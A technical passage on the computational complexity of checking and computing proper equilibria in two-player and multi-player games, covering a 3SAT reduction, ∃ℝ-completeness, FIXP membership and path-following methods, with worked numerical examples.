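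One of their tests uses the game in which Bob hides a penny or teases Alice. Bob always teases in equilibrium, and the program shows that ε can't fall below 1/2 if Alice always guesses heads or always guesses tails. These two equilibria are the corners of the set of equilibria, and the proper equilibrium lies halfway between them, so the full procedure also tests mixtures of corners. *Proper Refinement of Nash Equilibria for Polymatrix Games*, also from 2012, extends the approach to polymatrix games.

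In their main test, both players get the same payoffs:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| **2** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| **3** | 2 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| **4** | 0 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| **5** | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 7 |

The game has seven equilibria at corners, and Belhaiza and colleagues classify four of them as proper. They mistakenly classify (5, 5) as not proper, with a smallest ε of 0.2894 when σ is 0.005. If a player's five strategies all earn different amounts, the least likely one has a probability of at most $\varepsilon^4/(1+\varepsilon+\dots+\varepsilon^4)$, so ε can't be below about 0.289 for any equilibrium at that σ. The equilibria they classify as proper had much smaller values of σ, between 0.00001 and 0.00006.

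The pair (5, 5) is proper, as the following weights show. The row player's strategies 5, 1, 4, 3 and 2 get weights 1, ε, ε², ε³ and ε⁴, and the column player's strategies 5, 3, 4, 2 and 1 get the same weights. With ε = 0.1, the row player's strategies earn 6.89, 6.81, 6.79, 1.44 and 0.97 in that order, and the column player's earn 6.99, 5.90, 5.08, 3.08 and 1.98. Each player's strategies have the same order by payoff as by weight, and this order stays the same for every smaller ε.

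Belhaiza and colleagues warn that numerical noise makes it risky to certify an equilibrium as proper from the program's output, and they recommend constructing the ε-proper profiles by hand. Sørensen's algorithm produces such profiles automatically, but the user can't choose which equilibrium they converge to.

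## Checking whether an equilibrium is proper

Sørensen's algorithm doesn't help check whether a given equilibrium is proper, because the algorithm may return a different one. Checking whether a strategy profile is a Nash equilibrium only requires comparing payoffs. Checking whether an equilibrium is perfect is nearly as easy with two players, since linear programming can test for weak dominance.

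In 2008, Miltersen didn't know whether it was easy to check that an equilibrium of a two-player game is proper. Hansen and Lund report that researchers later found polynomial-time tests for quasi-perfect and sequential equilibria of two-player game trees, which suggested that one might exist for proper equilibria too. But in 2018, Hansen and Lund proved that checking whether an equilibrium of a two-player game is proper is NP-complete, even if both players use a pure strategy.

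The hard part is finding how each player's strategies rank, because linear programming can do the rest. In their proof, Hansen and Lund build a game in which choosing a ranking amounts to choosing which variables of a logical formula are true.

### A game built from a formula

The formula has *n* variables. A literal is a variable or its negation, written +*x* or −*x*. A clause is a group of three literals on three different variables, and it is satisfied if at least one of the literals is true. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. It is NP-complete.

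In 2003, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed how to turn such a formula into a symmetric two-player game. Each player can choose any literal, any variable, any clause, or an extra strategy *f*. The row player's payoffs are:

| | a literal | a variable or clause | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **literal** | 1, but −2 against its opposite | −2 | −2 |
| **variable *x*** | 2, but 2 − *n* against +*x* or −*x* | −2 | −2 |
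| **clause *c*** | 2, but 2 − *n* against a literal in *c* | −2 | −2 |
| ***f*** | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The pair (*f*, *f*) is always an equilibrium. If an assignment satisfies the formula, it is also an equilibrium for both players to choose at random among the *n* true literals. Each true literal then earns 1, because neither player ever plays the negation of a literal the other plays, and *f* also earns 1. A variable earns 2 − *n* against one of the true literals and 2 against the others, which averages 1. A clause with *k* true literals earns 2 − *k* on average, so it earns at most 1 if the assignment satisfies it. If the assignment made a clause false, that clause would earn 2 and the players would switch to it. The variable strategies similarly prevent the players from leaving out a variable.

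Conitzer and Sandholm proved that there are no other equilibria, so deciding whether the game has a second equilibrium is as hard as 3SAT. But the equilibria that come from satisfying assignments aren't perfect, because *f* weakly dominates every literal. Hansen and Lund therefore reduce *f*'s payoff against literals, variables and clauses to 1/2. They also raise its payoff against itself to 2 and lower a literal's payoff against its opposite to −4*n*. Finally, they add a strategy *g* that gives both players 1 if either chooses it.

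The proof needs one more change, which the published version lacks. In the published game, variables and clauses still earn −2 against anything other than a literal or *g*, just as literals do. Choosing a variable at random then earns 1 against every literal, so this mixture weakly dominates every literal. Some variable therefore always earns more than a given literal, and properness makes literals rare. With few literals to exploit, variables and clauses do worse than *f*, so *f* becomes by far the likeliest mistake. But *f* earns 2 against *f*, so both players would abandon *g*, and (*g*, *g*) would never be proper, whatever the formula. Replacing −2 with −3 in the variable and clause rows repairs the proof:

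| | a literal | a variable or clause | *f* | *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **literal** | 1, but −4*n* against its opposite | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| **variable *x*** | 2, but 2 − *n* against +*x* or −*x* | −3 | −3 | 1 |
| **clause *c*** | 2, but 2 − *n* against a literal in *c* | −3 | −3 | 1 |
| ***f*** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| ***g*** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The strategy pair (*g*, *g*) is a Nash equilibrium for every formula, since every strategy earns 1 against *g*. It is also perfect for every formula, because *g* is the only best reply to an opponent whose mistakes are nearly all variable strategies. It is proper exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

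### From an assignment to trembles

Suppose that an assignment satisfies the formula. Both players use the following weights, scaled to sum to 1:

| Strategy | Weight |
|---|---|
| *g* | 1 |
| each true literal | ε |
| each variable | ε² |
| each clause with one true literal | ε³ |
| *f* | ε⁴ |
| each clause with two true literals | ε⁵ |
| each clause with three true literals | ε⁶ |
| each false literal | ε⁷ |

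For the profile to be ε-proper, the payoffs must fall in the same order as the weights. Take a formula with three variables and the single clause "*x*₁ or *x*₂ or *x*₃". The game has 12 strategies: six literals, three variables, the clause, *f* and *g*. Let *x*₁ be true and the other two variables false, so that the true literals are +*x*₁, −*x*₂ and −*x*₃. The table below shows how much less each strategy earns than *g*, before scaling:

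| Strategy | Weight | Loss compared with *g* | Loss if ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *g* | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| +*x*₁, −*x*₂, −*x*₃ | ε | 9ε² + 3ε³ + 3ε⁴ + 13ε⁷ | 0.0933013 |
| *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ | ε² | 12ε² + 4ε³ + 4ε⁴ | 0.1244000 |
| the clause | ε³ | 12ε² + 4ε³ + 4ε⁴ + 3ε⁷ | 0.1244003 |
| *f* | ε⁴ | 1.5ε + 1.5ε² + 0.5ε³ − ε⁴ + 1.5ε⁷ | 0.1654002 |
| −*x*₁, +*x*₂, +*x*₃ | ε⁷ | 13ε + 9ε² + 3ε³ + 3ε⁴ | 1.3933000 |

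The opponent's most likely mistakes are the three true literals. Against these, a variable has payoffs of 2, 2 and −1, which add up to 3, the same total as *g*'s three payoffs of 1. The clause also totals 3, because it contains only one true literal. The variables and the clause therefore lose nothing compared with *g* at the first power of ε. But *f* loses 1/2 against each true literal, and a false literal loses 13 against its opposite.

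The opponent plays variables at the next power of ε. A literal loses 3 against each variable, while a variable or clause loses 4, so the true literals rank ahead. If −3 were replaced by −2, both losses would be 3, and the variables would beat the true literals by 13ε⁷. The clause ranks just below the variables because it contains two of the three false literals.

The losses stay in this order for every smaller ε, so the profile is ε-proper and converges to (*g*, *g*). The same weights work for any satisfying assignment of any formula. The largest terms in the losses are then 3*n*ε² for true literals, 4*n*ε² for variables and for clauses with one true literal, *n*ε/2 for *f*, *n*ε for clauses with two true literals, 2*n*ε for clauses with three, and (4*n* + 1)ε for false literals.

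If all three variables are false instead, the most likely mistakes are −*x*₁, −*x*₂ and −*x*₃, none of which is in the clause. Playing the clause yields a payoff of 2 against each of them, so it does better than *g*, and the trembles no longer support (*g*, *g*).

### From trembles to an assignment

For the converse, if (*g*, *g*) is proper, then some sequence of ε-proper profiles converges to it, and we can read a satisfying assignment from the mistakes in these profiles.

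1. **Remove *g*.** Every strategy earns 1 against *g*, so the probability of *g* doesn't affect how the others rank. If we delete *g* and scale up the remaining probabilities, we get ε-proper profiles of the smaller game. Some subsequence converges to a proper equilibrium of that game, which is also a Nash equilibrium.
2. **Rule out (*f*, *f*).** Near (*g*, *g*), *g* must be a best reply, so nothing earns more than 1 against the opponent's mistakes. Since *f* earns 2 against *f*, the limit isn't (*f*, *f*). Neither player can play *f* for certain, because the other would then do so too.
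3. **Find the literals.** Each player uses some strategy other than *f*. It must earn at least as much as *f*, and so at least 1/2, which is possible only if the opponent plays literals. Both players therefore play literals. A literal earns at most 1 against other literals and −2 against everything else, so to earn 1/2 it needs an opponent who plays literals at least 5/6 of the time.
4. **Use the variables and clauses.** Let *Q* be the probability that the opponent plays a literal, and *P* the probability that the opponent plays +*x* or −*x*. The variable *x* earns 2*Q* − *nP* − 3(1 − *Q*). This can't exceed the payoff of a literal that the player uses, which is at most *Q* − 2(1 − *Q*). So *nP* is at least 2*Q* − 1, and therefore at least 2/3. Every pair of opposite literals has probability at least 2/(3*n*), and by the same calculation so do the three literals in every clause.
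5. **Read off the assignment.** In each pair, one literal has probability at least 1/(3*n*). Its opposite would earn the other player less than 0, so the other player doesn't use it and must play the same literal. The first player then can't use the opposite either. Both players therefore use the same literal from each pair, and we call that literal true.
6. **Check the clauses.** By step 4, the players use at least one literal from every clause. Every clause therefore contains a true literal, and the assignment satisfies the formula.

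The game is not much larger than the formula. For a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses, each player has 702 strategies, while the variables have about 10³⁰ possible assignments. A polynomial-time test for properness would decide whether any of these assignments satisfies the formula.

### A certificate for properness

NP-completeness also requires the problem to be in NP, so every proper equilibrium must have a short proof of properness that is quick to check. The weights in the example are such a proof. In general, a symbolic proper equilibrium that converges to the given equilibrium serves as a proof, because a checker only has to compute payoffs as polynomials in ε and compare them.

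Hansen and Lund only sketch the proof of this half of the theorem, but linear programming can fill in the details. There are finitely many ways to rank the two players' strategies, so at least one ranking allows ε-proper profiles arbitrarily close to the equilibrium as ε shrinks. For that ranking, a linear program finds the closest profile at a corner of the permitted set, where each probability is a ratio of two polynomials in ε whose coefficients have a reasonable number of digits. The same ratios give the closest corner for every small enough ε, and clearing their denominators turns them into polynomial weights. If the corner gives some strategies zero probability, we can mix in a small amount of other corners that give those strategies positive probability.

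This kind of certificate can prove that an equilibrium is proper, but not that it isn't. Unless NP equals coNP, some equilibria that aren't proper have no short proof of that fact.

### Why finding can be easier than recognising

Sørensen's algorithm puts the search for a proper equilibrium of a two-player game in PPAD, which probably contains no NP-hard problem. Finding a proper equilibrium may therefore be easier than recognising one. This is possible because a search algorithm can return any proper equilibrium, but a checker must answer correctly for whichever equilibrium it is given.

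In Hansen and Lund's game, *f* is the only best reply to *f*, so (*f*, *f*) is a strict equilibrium and therefore proper. An algorithm that needs to find only one proper equilibrium can return (*f*, *f*) without determining whether the formula is satisfiable. Satisfiability matters only when checking whether (*g*, *g*) is proper.

A search algorithm can also construct the trembles along with the equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues point out that symbolic strategies do this and so avoid the hardness of checking. Without symbolic strategies, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues note, the search problem is unlikely to belong to TFNP, the class of search problems that always have a solution and whose solutions are quick to check.

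### Three or more players

Even perfect equilibria are hard to check in games with three players. Miltersen proved this using the minmax value, the lowest expected payoff to which players 2 and 3 can hold player 1 if they randomise independently and player 1 best-responds.

For example, suppose that players 2 and 3 each choose *a* or *b*, and player 1 bets on one of three events: both opponents choose *a*, player 2 chooses *b*, or player 3 chooses *b*. A correct bet pays 1. If players 2 and 3 choose *a* with probabilities *p* and *q*, the bets earn *pq*, 1 − *p* and 1 − *q*. The opponents do best by making all three equal, which requires

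$$p=q,\qquad p^2=1-p,\qquad p=\frac{\sqrt5-1}{2}\approx 0.618$$

The minmax value is therefore about 0.382. If the opponents could coordinate, they would choose (*a*, *a*), (*a*, *b*) and (*b*, *a*) equally often and hold player 1's payoff to 1/3. A linear program would find this solution.

Miltersen adds a strategy "quit" for each player. Players 2 and 3 now always get 0. Player 1 gets a fixed amount *r* if anyone quits, and the bets pay as before if nobody does. Everyone quitting is a Nash equilibrium. Player 1's choice matters only if both opponents mistakenly fail to quit, so quitting is a best reply only if their mistakes keep the expected payoff of every bet at *r* or less. If *r* is 0.39, the opponents can do this by choosing *a* with probability 0.618 whenever they fail to quit, so the equilibrium is perfect. If *r* is 0.38, no independent mistakes can do this, so the equilibrium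 is not perfect.

A test for perfection would therefore determine whether the minmax value is above or below *r*, which Christian Borgs and others had shown to be NP-hard. In *Approximability and Parameterized Complexity of Minmax Values*, Hansen, Hansen and colleagues show that it is NP-hard even to compute the value to a number of digits proportional to the logarithm of the game's size.

The same game works for proper equilibrium. Players 2 and 3 always get 0, so none of their mistakes is worse than another, and properness doesn't restrict how they make mistakes. Player 1's mistakes must follow Myerson's ranking, but they don't affect anyone else's choice.

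*The Computational Complexity of Trembling Hand Perfection and Other Equilibrium Refinements* (Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen, 2010) extends the hardness result to sequential and quasi-perfect equilibria. It also proves that checking any of these refinements is at least as hard as the square-root sum problem. The betting example suggests why, since its minmax value is (3 − √5)/2 and comparing that with *r* means comparing √5 with a fraction. Larger games can involve much more complicated irrational numbers.

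In three-player games where all players have the same payoffs, we can find a perfect equilibrium in polynomial time, but *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) proves that checking whether a given pure profile is perfect is NP-hard. To find a perfect equilibrium, we require every pure strategy to have probability at least ε and let each player choose one strategy to receive the remaining probability. There are only as many combinations of these choices as entries in the payoff table, so we can compute the common payoff of each as a polynomial in ε and pick the combination whose payoff is highest for small ε. No player can raise this payoff alone, so letting ε go to 0 gives a perfect equilibrium.

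### The existential theory of the reals

Hansen (2017) showed in *The Real Computational Complexity of Minmax Value and Equilibrium Refinements* that checking whether an equilibrium is perfect or proper is ∃ℝ-complete for games with three or more players. ∃ℝ is the class of problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

The minmax question has this form. In the betting game, it asks whether some *p* and *q* between 0 and 1 satisfy

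$$pq\le r,\qquad 1-p\le r,\qquad 1-q\le r$$

Conversely, Hansen proved that minmax questions about three-player games can encode every problem in the class. Miltersen's game then extends this hardness result to checking whether an equilibrium is perfect or proper.

∃ℝ contains NP, because polynomial equations can express logical formulas. The equation *x*(1 − *x*) = 0 forces *x* to be 0 or 1, and (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*)(1 − *z*) = 0 then requires at least one of three such variables to be 1. But a solution of a general system may not work as a certificate, since it can be irrational, or far too long to write down if the equations encode repeated squaring. The best known upper bound for ∃ℝ is PSPACE, and nobody knows whether the class is larger than NP.

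In 2008, Miltersen left open whether checking perfect or proper equilibria of three-player games is in NP. One candidate certificate was a list of beliefs like those of Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, but Miltersen didn't know whether a short enough list always exists. Hansen's result implies that all these equilibria have short certificates of some kind only if NP equals ∃ℝ.

The table below compares known results on checking the main refinements. For sequential equilibrium, the checker receives only the strategies and must decide whether suitable beliefs exist. The last two rows concern game trees.

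| Equilibrium to check | Two players | Three or more players |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Perfect | polynomial time | ∃ℝ-complete |
| Proper | NP-complete | ∃ℝ-complete |
| Quasi-perfect | polynomial time | ∃ℝ-complete |
| Sequential | polynomial time | ∃ℝ-complete |

Many questions about Nash equilibria are also ∃ℝ-complete with three or more players. One is whether a game has an equilibrium in which no probability exceeds a given bound, a result that Bilò and Mavronicolas credit to Marcus Schaefer and Daniel Štefankovič in *A Catalog of ∃R-Complete Decision Problems About Nash Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*. Another is whether a game has a strong equilibrium, from which no group of players can profitably deviate together. Berthelsen and Hansen (2020) prove this in *On the Computational Complexity of Decision Problems about Multi-Player Nash Equilibria*;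 earlier work had claimed that the problem was NP-complete. A game may have no equilibrium of either kind, whereas every game has a proper equilibrium.

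## Three or more players

For games with three or more players, Etessami asked in 2014 whether finding a rational profile close to a proper equilibrium is in FIXPa, the class of approximate fixed-point problems. Hansen and Lund proved in 2018 that it is. Finding a point near a Nash equilibrium is FIXPa-hard, so the problem is FIXPa-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for approximating Nash equilibria would therefore give one for approximating proper equilibria, even though proper equilibria are much harder to recognise.

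The proof requires a function whose fixed points all lie close to proper equilibria. Hansen and Lund built on Etessami and colleagues' construction for perfect equilibrium. That construction is simpler because perfect equilibrium doesn't require mistakes to be ranked. From here on, γ is the permitted distance from an equilibrium, since the proof for proper equilibrium uses δ for something else.

### The simpler case of perfect equilibrium

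Etessami and colleagues first fix a small ε and define a function that turns one profile into another. For each player, it works in two steps:

1. Add to each strategy's probability the payoff that the strategy earns against the other players.
2. Subtract the same amount *t* from each of these sums, and replace any result below ε with ε. Choose *t* so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

In this example, ε is 0.1 and both players of a two-by-two game get 1 at (top, left) and 0 otherwise. If both players use the probabilities (0.1, 0.9), the first strategy earns 0.1 and the second earns 0. Adding each strategy's payoff to its probability gives 0.2 and 0.9, and subtracting 0.05 from each sum gives (0.15, 0.85), so this profile isn't a fixed point. If both players use (0.9, 0.1), the sums are 1.8 and 0.1. Subtracting 0.9 from each gives 0.9 and −0.8, and the floor raises −0.8 to 0.1. The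 function returns (0.9, 0.1), so this profile is a fixed point.

At a fixed point, a strategy with probability above ε has a payoff of exactly *t*, because adding the payoff and subtracting *t* leaves its probability unchanged. A strategy with probability ε has a payoff of at most *t*. Every strategy with probability above ε is therefore a best reply, so the profile is an ε-perfect equilibrium.

The definition of FIXP allows only arithmetic, max and min, so the function needs a formula for *t*. A sorting network, which uses only max and min, can put a player's *m* sums in decreasing order $z_1\ge z_2\ge\dots\ge z_m$. Then

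$$t=\max_{1\le l\le m}\;\frac{z_1+\dots+z_l+(m-l)\varepsilon-1}{l}$$

In the first example above, *l* = 1 gives 0.9 + 0.1 − 1 = 0 and *l* = 2 gives (1.1 − 1)/2 = 0.05, so *t* is 0.05.

An ε-perfect equilibrium can be far from any perfect one if ε is too large. Suppose the column player always does better playing left than right. The row player gets 0 from T, and B gives −1 against left and 1,000 against right. The only Nash equilibrium is (T, left). But if ε is 0.01, the column player may play right 1% of the time, which makes B's expected payoff about 9, so a profile in which the row player almost always plays B is ε-perfect. Ruling out such a profile requires an ε below about 0.001.

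For any particular game and any γ > 0, there is an ε small enough that every ε-perfect equilibrium lies within γ of some perfect equilibrium. Otherwise, there would be a sequence of ε-perfect equilibria, with ε approaching 0, that all lie more than γ from every perfect equilibrium. Some subsequence would converge, and its limit would be a perfect equilibrium by definition. This is a contradiction, because every equilibrium in the subsequence would be more than γ from that limit.

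This argument doesn't say how small ε must be. To find out, Etessami and colleagues write the claim "every ε-perfect equilibrium lies within γ of a perfect one" as a logical formula about real numbers. They then apply quantifier elimination, which removes phrases such as "for every *x*" and "there is a *y*". For example, "there is an *x* with *x*² + *bx* + 1 = 0" becomes *b*² ≥ 4. What remains is a set of polynomial conditions on ε alone. Known bounds on the degrees and coefficients of these polynomials show that the claim holds whenever

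$$\varepsilon\le\min(\gamma,1/B)^{\,n^{cM^3}}$$

where *n* is the number of players, *M* is the total number of their pure strategies, *B* is the largest payoff in absolute value (all payoffs are whole numbers), and *c* is a constant.

Such an ε would take exponentially many digits to write out, but the function can compute it by repeated squaring. Each squaring doubles the exponent, so about $cM^3\log_2 n$ multiplications are enough. Etessami and colleagues call this ε a "virtual infinitesimal". They choose it using γ/2 in place of γ, so every fixed point is within γ/2 of a perfect equilibrium. Any point within γ/2 of a fixed point is then within γ of a perfect equilibrium, which puts the problem in FIXPa.

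### Why ranking mistakes is harder

This function doesn't carry over to proper equilibrium, because Myerson's condition changes abruptly when two payoffs tie. If one strategy earns slightly more than another, the second may have at most ε times the first one's probability. If the second earns slightly more, the limit is reversed. No continuous function of the payoffs can produce probabilities that respect both limits. Myerson's existence proof avoids this problem by allowing a whole set of strategies at a tie, but FIXP uses ordinary continuous functions.

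Hansen and Lund therefore use a weaker condition that Etessami had suggested. A fully mixed profile is a *δ-almost ε-proper equilibrium* if, for each player, strategy *k* has at most ε times the probability of strategy ℓ whenever ℓ earns at least δ more than *k*. Smaller payoff differences impose no restriction, so a function can change the probabilities gradually as the difference grows from 0 to δ.

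The slack δ must be much smaller than ε, as Myerson's three-by-three game shows. In that game, strategy 1 earns *a* − 2*c* more than strategy 2 when the opponent plays 1 with probability *a* and 3 with probability *c*. If ε is 0.1 and both players use the probabilities (0.005, 0.9946, 0.0004), strategy 1 earns 0.0042 more than strategy 2, so the profile isn't ε-proper. But if δ is 0.01, that difference is too small to count, so this profile, which is close to (2, 2), is δ-almost ε-proper.

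Requiring a minimum probability for each strategy prevents this when δ is small enough. Hansen and Lund use Myerson's minimum of $\varepsilon^m/m$ for a player with *m* strategies, which is about 0.00033 here. Strategy 3 must have at least this probability and at most a tenth of the probability of strategy 1, so strategy 1 has a probability of at least 0.0033. Strategy 1 therefore earns at least 0.0027 more than strategy 2, and any δ below 0.0027 excludes profiles near (2, 2). Without a minimum, the probability of strategy 1 could be arbitrarily small, and no fixed δ would exclude these profiles.

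### Lowering probabilities until they rank correctly

Hansen and Lund's function starts from the players' payoffs and constructs probabilities that rank mistakes correctly. Its basic component chooses between two numbers *x* and *y* according to a payoff difference *z*, and interpolates when the difference is small:

$$\mathrm{Sel}_\delta(x,y,z)=\begin{cases}x & \text{if } z\le 0\\[2pt](1-z/\delta)\,x+(z/\delta)\,y & \text{if } 0\le z\le\delta\\[2pt] y & \text{if } z\ge\delta\end{cases}$$

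If *x* is 0.3, *y* is 0.03 and δ is 0.01, for example, a difference of 0.005 gives 0.165.

Suppose a player's strategies earn $v_1,\dots,v_m$ and currently have the weights $x_1,\dots,x_m$. One round of Hansen and Lund's operator replaces every weight at once:

$$x_k\;\longrightarrow\;\min_{\ell}\;\mathrm{Sel}_\delta(x_k,\;\varepsilon x_\ell,\;v_\ell-v_k)$$

If ℓ earns at least δ more than *k*, the new weight of *k* is at most ε times the old weight of ℓ. If ℓ earns no more than *k*, ℓ has no effect on the weight of *k*. The operator never raises a weight, since choosing ℓ = *k* gives $x_k$ itself. If a round changes no weights, they satisfy the δ-almost ε-proper condition.

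Take three strategies that earn 1, 0.995 and 0.98, and let ε and δ both be 0.01. The first two payoffs differ by half of δ, and the third is more than δ below both. Starting with equal weights of 1, which stand for the uniform distribution, the operator produces:

| Round | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 | Ratio of 3 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.505 | 0.01 | 0.0198 |
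| 2 | 1 | 0.2575 | 0.00505 | 0.0196 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.13375 | 0.002575 | 0.0193 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.071875 | 0.0013375 | 0.0186 |
| 18 | 1 | 0.010004 | 0.000100 | 0.0100 |

In each round, strategy 2 moves halfway towards ε times the weight of strategy 1, while strategy 3 receives ε times the weight that strategy 2 had one round earlier. Because strategy 2's weight has since fallen, the ratio of strategy 3's weight to strategy 2's stays slightly above 0.01. If the first two payoffs were closer together, strategy 2 would fall more slowly and the ratio would be closer to 0.01. A lag of one round pushes the ratio far above 0.01 only if the better strategy's weight has just fallen by a large factor.

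Hansen and Lund make this precise by calculating how long large falls can continue. Call a fall sharp if a weight drops to less than √ε of its previous value. If ℓ has not fallen sharply in the latest round and earns at least δ more than *k*, then *k* has at most √ε times the weight of ℓ. So it is enough to wait until sharp falls have stopped:

1. The best strategy's weight never falls.
2. The new weight of *k* depends only on the old weights of *k* and of the strategies that earn more. Multiplying all these old weights by √ε would multiply the new one by √ε. So if none of them fell sharply in one round, *k* doesn't fall sharply in the next.
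3. Consider the strategies from best to worst. Once all the better ones have stopped falling sharply, *k* either falls sharply in the next round or has stopped too.
4. No weight ever drops below $\varepsilon^{m-1}$ times its starting value, so it can fall sharply at most 2(*m* − 1) times.

With *m* − 1 strategies below the best, all sharp falls end within 2(*m* − 1)² rounds. Hansen and Lund use 2*m*², which is 18 rounds for three strategies. The resulting weights satisfy the condition with √ε in place of ε, so Hansen and Lund run the operator with ε² to satisfy it with ε. This lowers the floor, which requires a smaller δ but doesn't change the form of the bound.

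The whole function computes every player's payoffs from the current profile, runs the operator from the uniform distribution, and scales the weights to sum to 1. At a fixed point, the probabilities of mistakes are in the correct order for the payoffs that the profile produces, so the profile is δ-almost ε-proper. For a player with three strategies, the function uses 18 rounds of nine selections each. In general, the number of operations is polynomial in the size of the payoff table.

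The function is continuous and maps a closed, bounded, convex set into itself, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point. If we fix ε and let δ go to 0, the fixed points have a limit that is ε-proper, because the floor keeps it fully mixed. Letting ε go to 0 then gives a proper equilibrium. This proves Myerson's existence theorem without using Kakutani's fixed-point theorem.

### How small ε and δ must be

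As in the proof for perfect equilibrium, quantifier elimination gives bounds that work for every game. With constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, it is enough to choose

$$\varepsilon\le\min(\gamma,1/B)^{\,n^{c_1M^3}},\qquad \delta\le\min(\gamma,\varepsilon,1/B)^{\,n^{c_2M^2}}$$

The first bound ensures that every ε-proper equilibrium is within γ of a proper one. The second ensures that every δ-almost ε-proper equilibrium is within γ of an ε-proper one. Hansen and Lund use γ/4 in place of γ in each bound and allow an error of γ/2 in approximating the fixed point, so the total error is at most γ.

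For a game with three players, three strategies each (nine in all), payoffs of at most 100, and a permitted distance of 0.01, the circuit would start from 0.0025 and square it 1,156 times even if $c_1$ were only 1. The resulting ε would have about 2.5 × 10³⁴⁸ zeros after the decimal point. The circuit then squares ε repeatedly to obtain δ.

These sizes make the proof useless as a practical method. Computing ε takes only 1,156 multiplications if each number counts as one unit, but no computer could store its digits. We also can't ignore the tiny numbers, because they determine which of the tied strategies is better. The bounds cover the worst case, so a much larger ε may be enough in a particular game. In Myerson's game, every ε-proper equilibrium with ε = 0.01 gives strategy 1 a probability of at least 0.99. But nobody knows an easy way to tell in advance which ε will work for a general game.

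### Computing an ε-proper equilibrium exactly

Hansen and Lund couldn't show that finding an exact ε-proper equilibrium is in FIXP, which is why they needed δ. Filos-Ratsikas, Hansen and colleagues (2021), in *FIXP-membership via Convex Optimization*, answered this question: the problem is in FIXP for any number of players. Their proof writes Myerson's condition for the new probabilities *y*, given payoffs at the current profile *x*, as

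$$\max\bigl(0,\;U_i(x_{-i};\ell)-U_i(x_{-i};k)\bigr)\cdot\bigl(y_i(k)-\varepsilon\,y_i(\ell)\bigr)\le 0$$

If $\ell$ earns more than $k$, the first factor is positive and the inequality requires $y_i(k)\le\varepsilon y_i(\ell)$. Otherwise, the first factor is zero and there is no restriction. The coefficients change continuously with the payoffs, even though the set of permitted probabilities can change suddenly.

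A reusable component called an OPT-gate finds a *y* that satisfies all these inequalities. It is a forerunner of the component for piecewise linear functions that was later used to prove the PPAD results for two-player and polymatrix games. Its output only has to be correct at a fixed point, so continuous operations can imitate a jump. For example, we can add a variable *s* between 0 and 1 that the function replaces with *s* + *z*, cut off at 0 and 1. At a fixed point, *s* must be 1 if *z* is positive and 0 if *z* is negative, but it can take any value if *z* is zero.

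This removes δ and the 2*m*² rounds from the proof. Approximating a proper equilibrium still requires the tiny ε, because the new result concerns a fixed ε and a proper equilibrium is a limit as ε goes to zero. Etessami and colleagues had left open whether computing an exact perfect equilibrium is in FIXP, though they called the approximate version arguably "the real thing" for ordinary computers.

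### Following a path of equilibria

Numerical methods start with a game whose solution is obvious, rather than with a tiny ε, and gradually change it into the game they need to solve, following the solution as it moves. Herings and Peeters (2006) survey these path-following, or homotopy, methods for Nash equilibria and refinements in *Homotopy Methods to Compute Equilibria in Game Theory*. Yamamoto (1993) gave the first one for proper equilibria with any number of players in *A Path-Following Procedure to Find a Proper Equilibrium of Finite Games*. According to Hou, Cao and Dang (2026), in *Characterization and Computation of Normal-Form Proper Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, Yamamoto's procedure builds on Kohlberg and Mertens's orderings, and its path consists of smooth pieces joined at corners.

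We can define such a path using the ε-permutahedron. The path starts at ε = 1, where all orderings give the same probabilities, so the set contains only the uniform distribution. As ε falls, the set grows and the Nash equilibria of the restricted game remain ε-proper, so the path leads to a proper equilibrium if we can follow it until ε reaches 0.

In Myerson's game, the complete path looks like this:

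| What the players do | ε | Probabilities of 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| rank 2 first, then 1, then 3 | 0.75 | 0.324, 0.432, 0.243 |
| first corner | 0.5 | 0.286, 0.571, 0.143 |
| shift from 2 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.367, 0.449, 0.184 |
| second corner | 0.707 | 0.453, 0.320, 0.227 |
| rank 1 first, then 2, then 3 | 0.5 | 0.571, 0.286, 0.143 |
| the same | 0.1 | 0.901, 0.090, 0.009 |

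Against an opponent who plays all three strategies equally often, strategies 1, 2 and 3 have expected payoffs of −2.67, −2.33 and −7.67. Both players therefore rank strategy 2 first, and this ranking remains optimal as ε falls from 1 to 0.5. At 0.5, strategy 3 is half as likely as strategy 1, and strategies 1 and 2 tie. If ε fell any further, strategy 1 would be better than strategy 2, and both players would have to change their ranking suddenly.

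The path instead turns back, and ε rises from 0.5 to 0.707 while the players shift probability from strategy 2 to strategy 1 just fast enough to keep the two tied. At 0.707 they rank strategy 1 first. From there ε can fall to 0, and the path ends at (1, 1). A program that only lowered ε would lose the path at the first corner, so these methods measure progress by distance along the path.

Unless the payoffs are exceptional, the equilibria for all values of ε form separate curves, which can end only at ε = 1 or as ε approaches 0. There is only one profile at ε = 1, so the curve that starts there can't return and must continue towards 0. But exceptional payoffs are common here, since refinements matter mainly in games with ties. This may explain why Miltersen and Sørensen found it unclear when Yamamoto's method was guaranteed to succeed.

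With three players, the equations along the path are no longer linear. In the earlier circle game, each player goes in or stays out, and in the only equilibrium everyone goes in with probability (√3 − 1)/2, or about 0.366. At ε = 1, all three go in half the time, and going in earns −0.5. As ε falls, they therefore go in as rarely as the permutahedron allows, with probability ε/(1 + ε). When ε reaches 0.577, this probability is 0.366 and the players are indifferent. The path then stays at the equilibrium as ε falls to 0.

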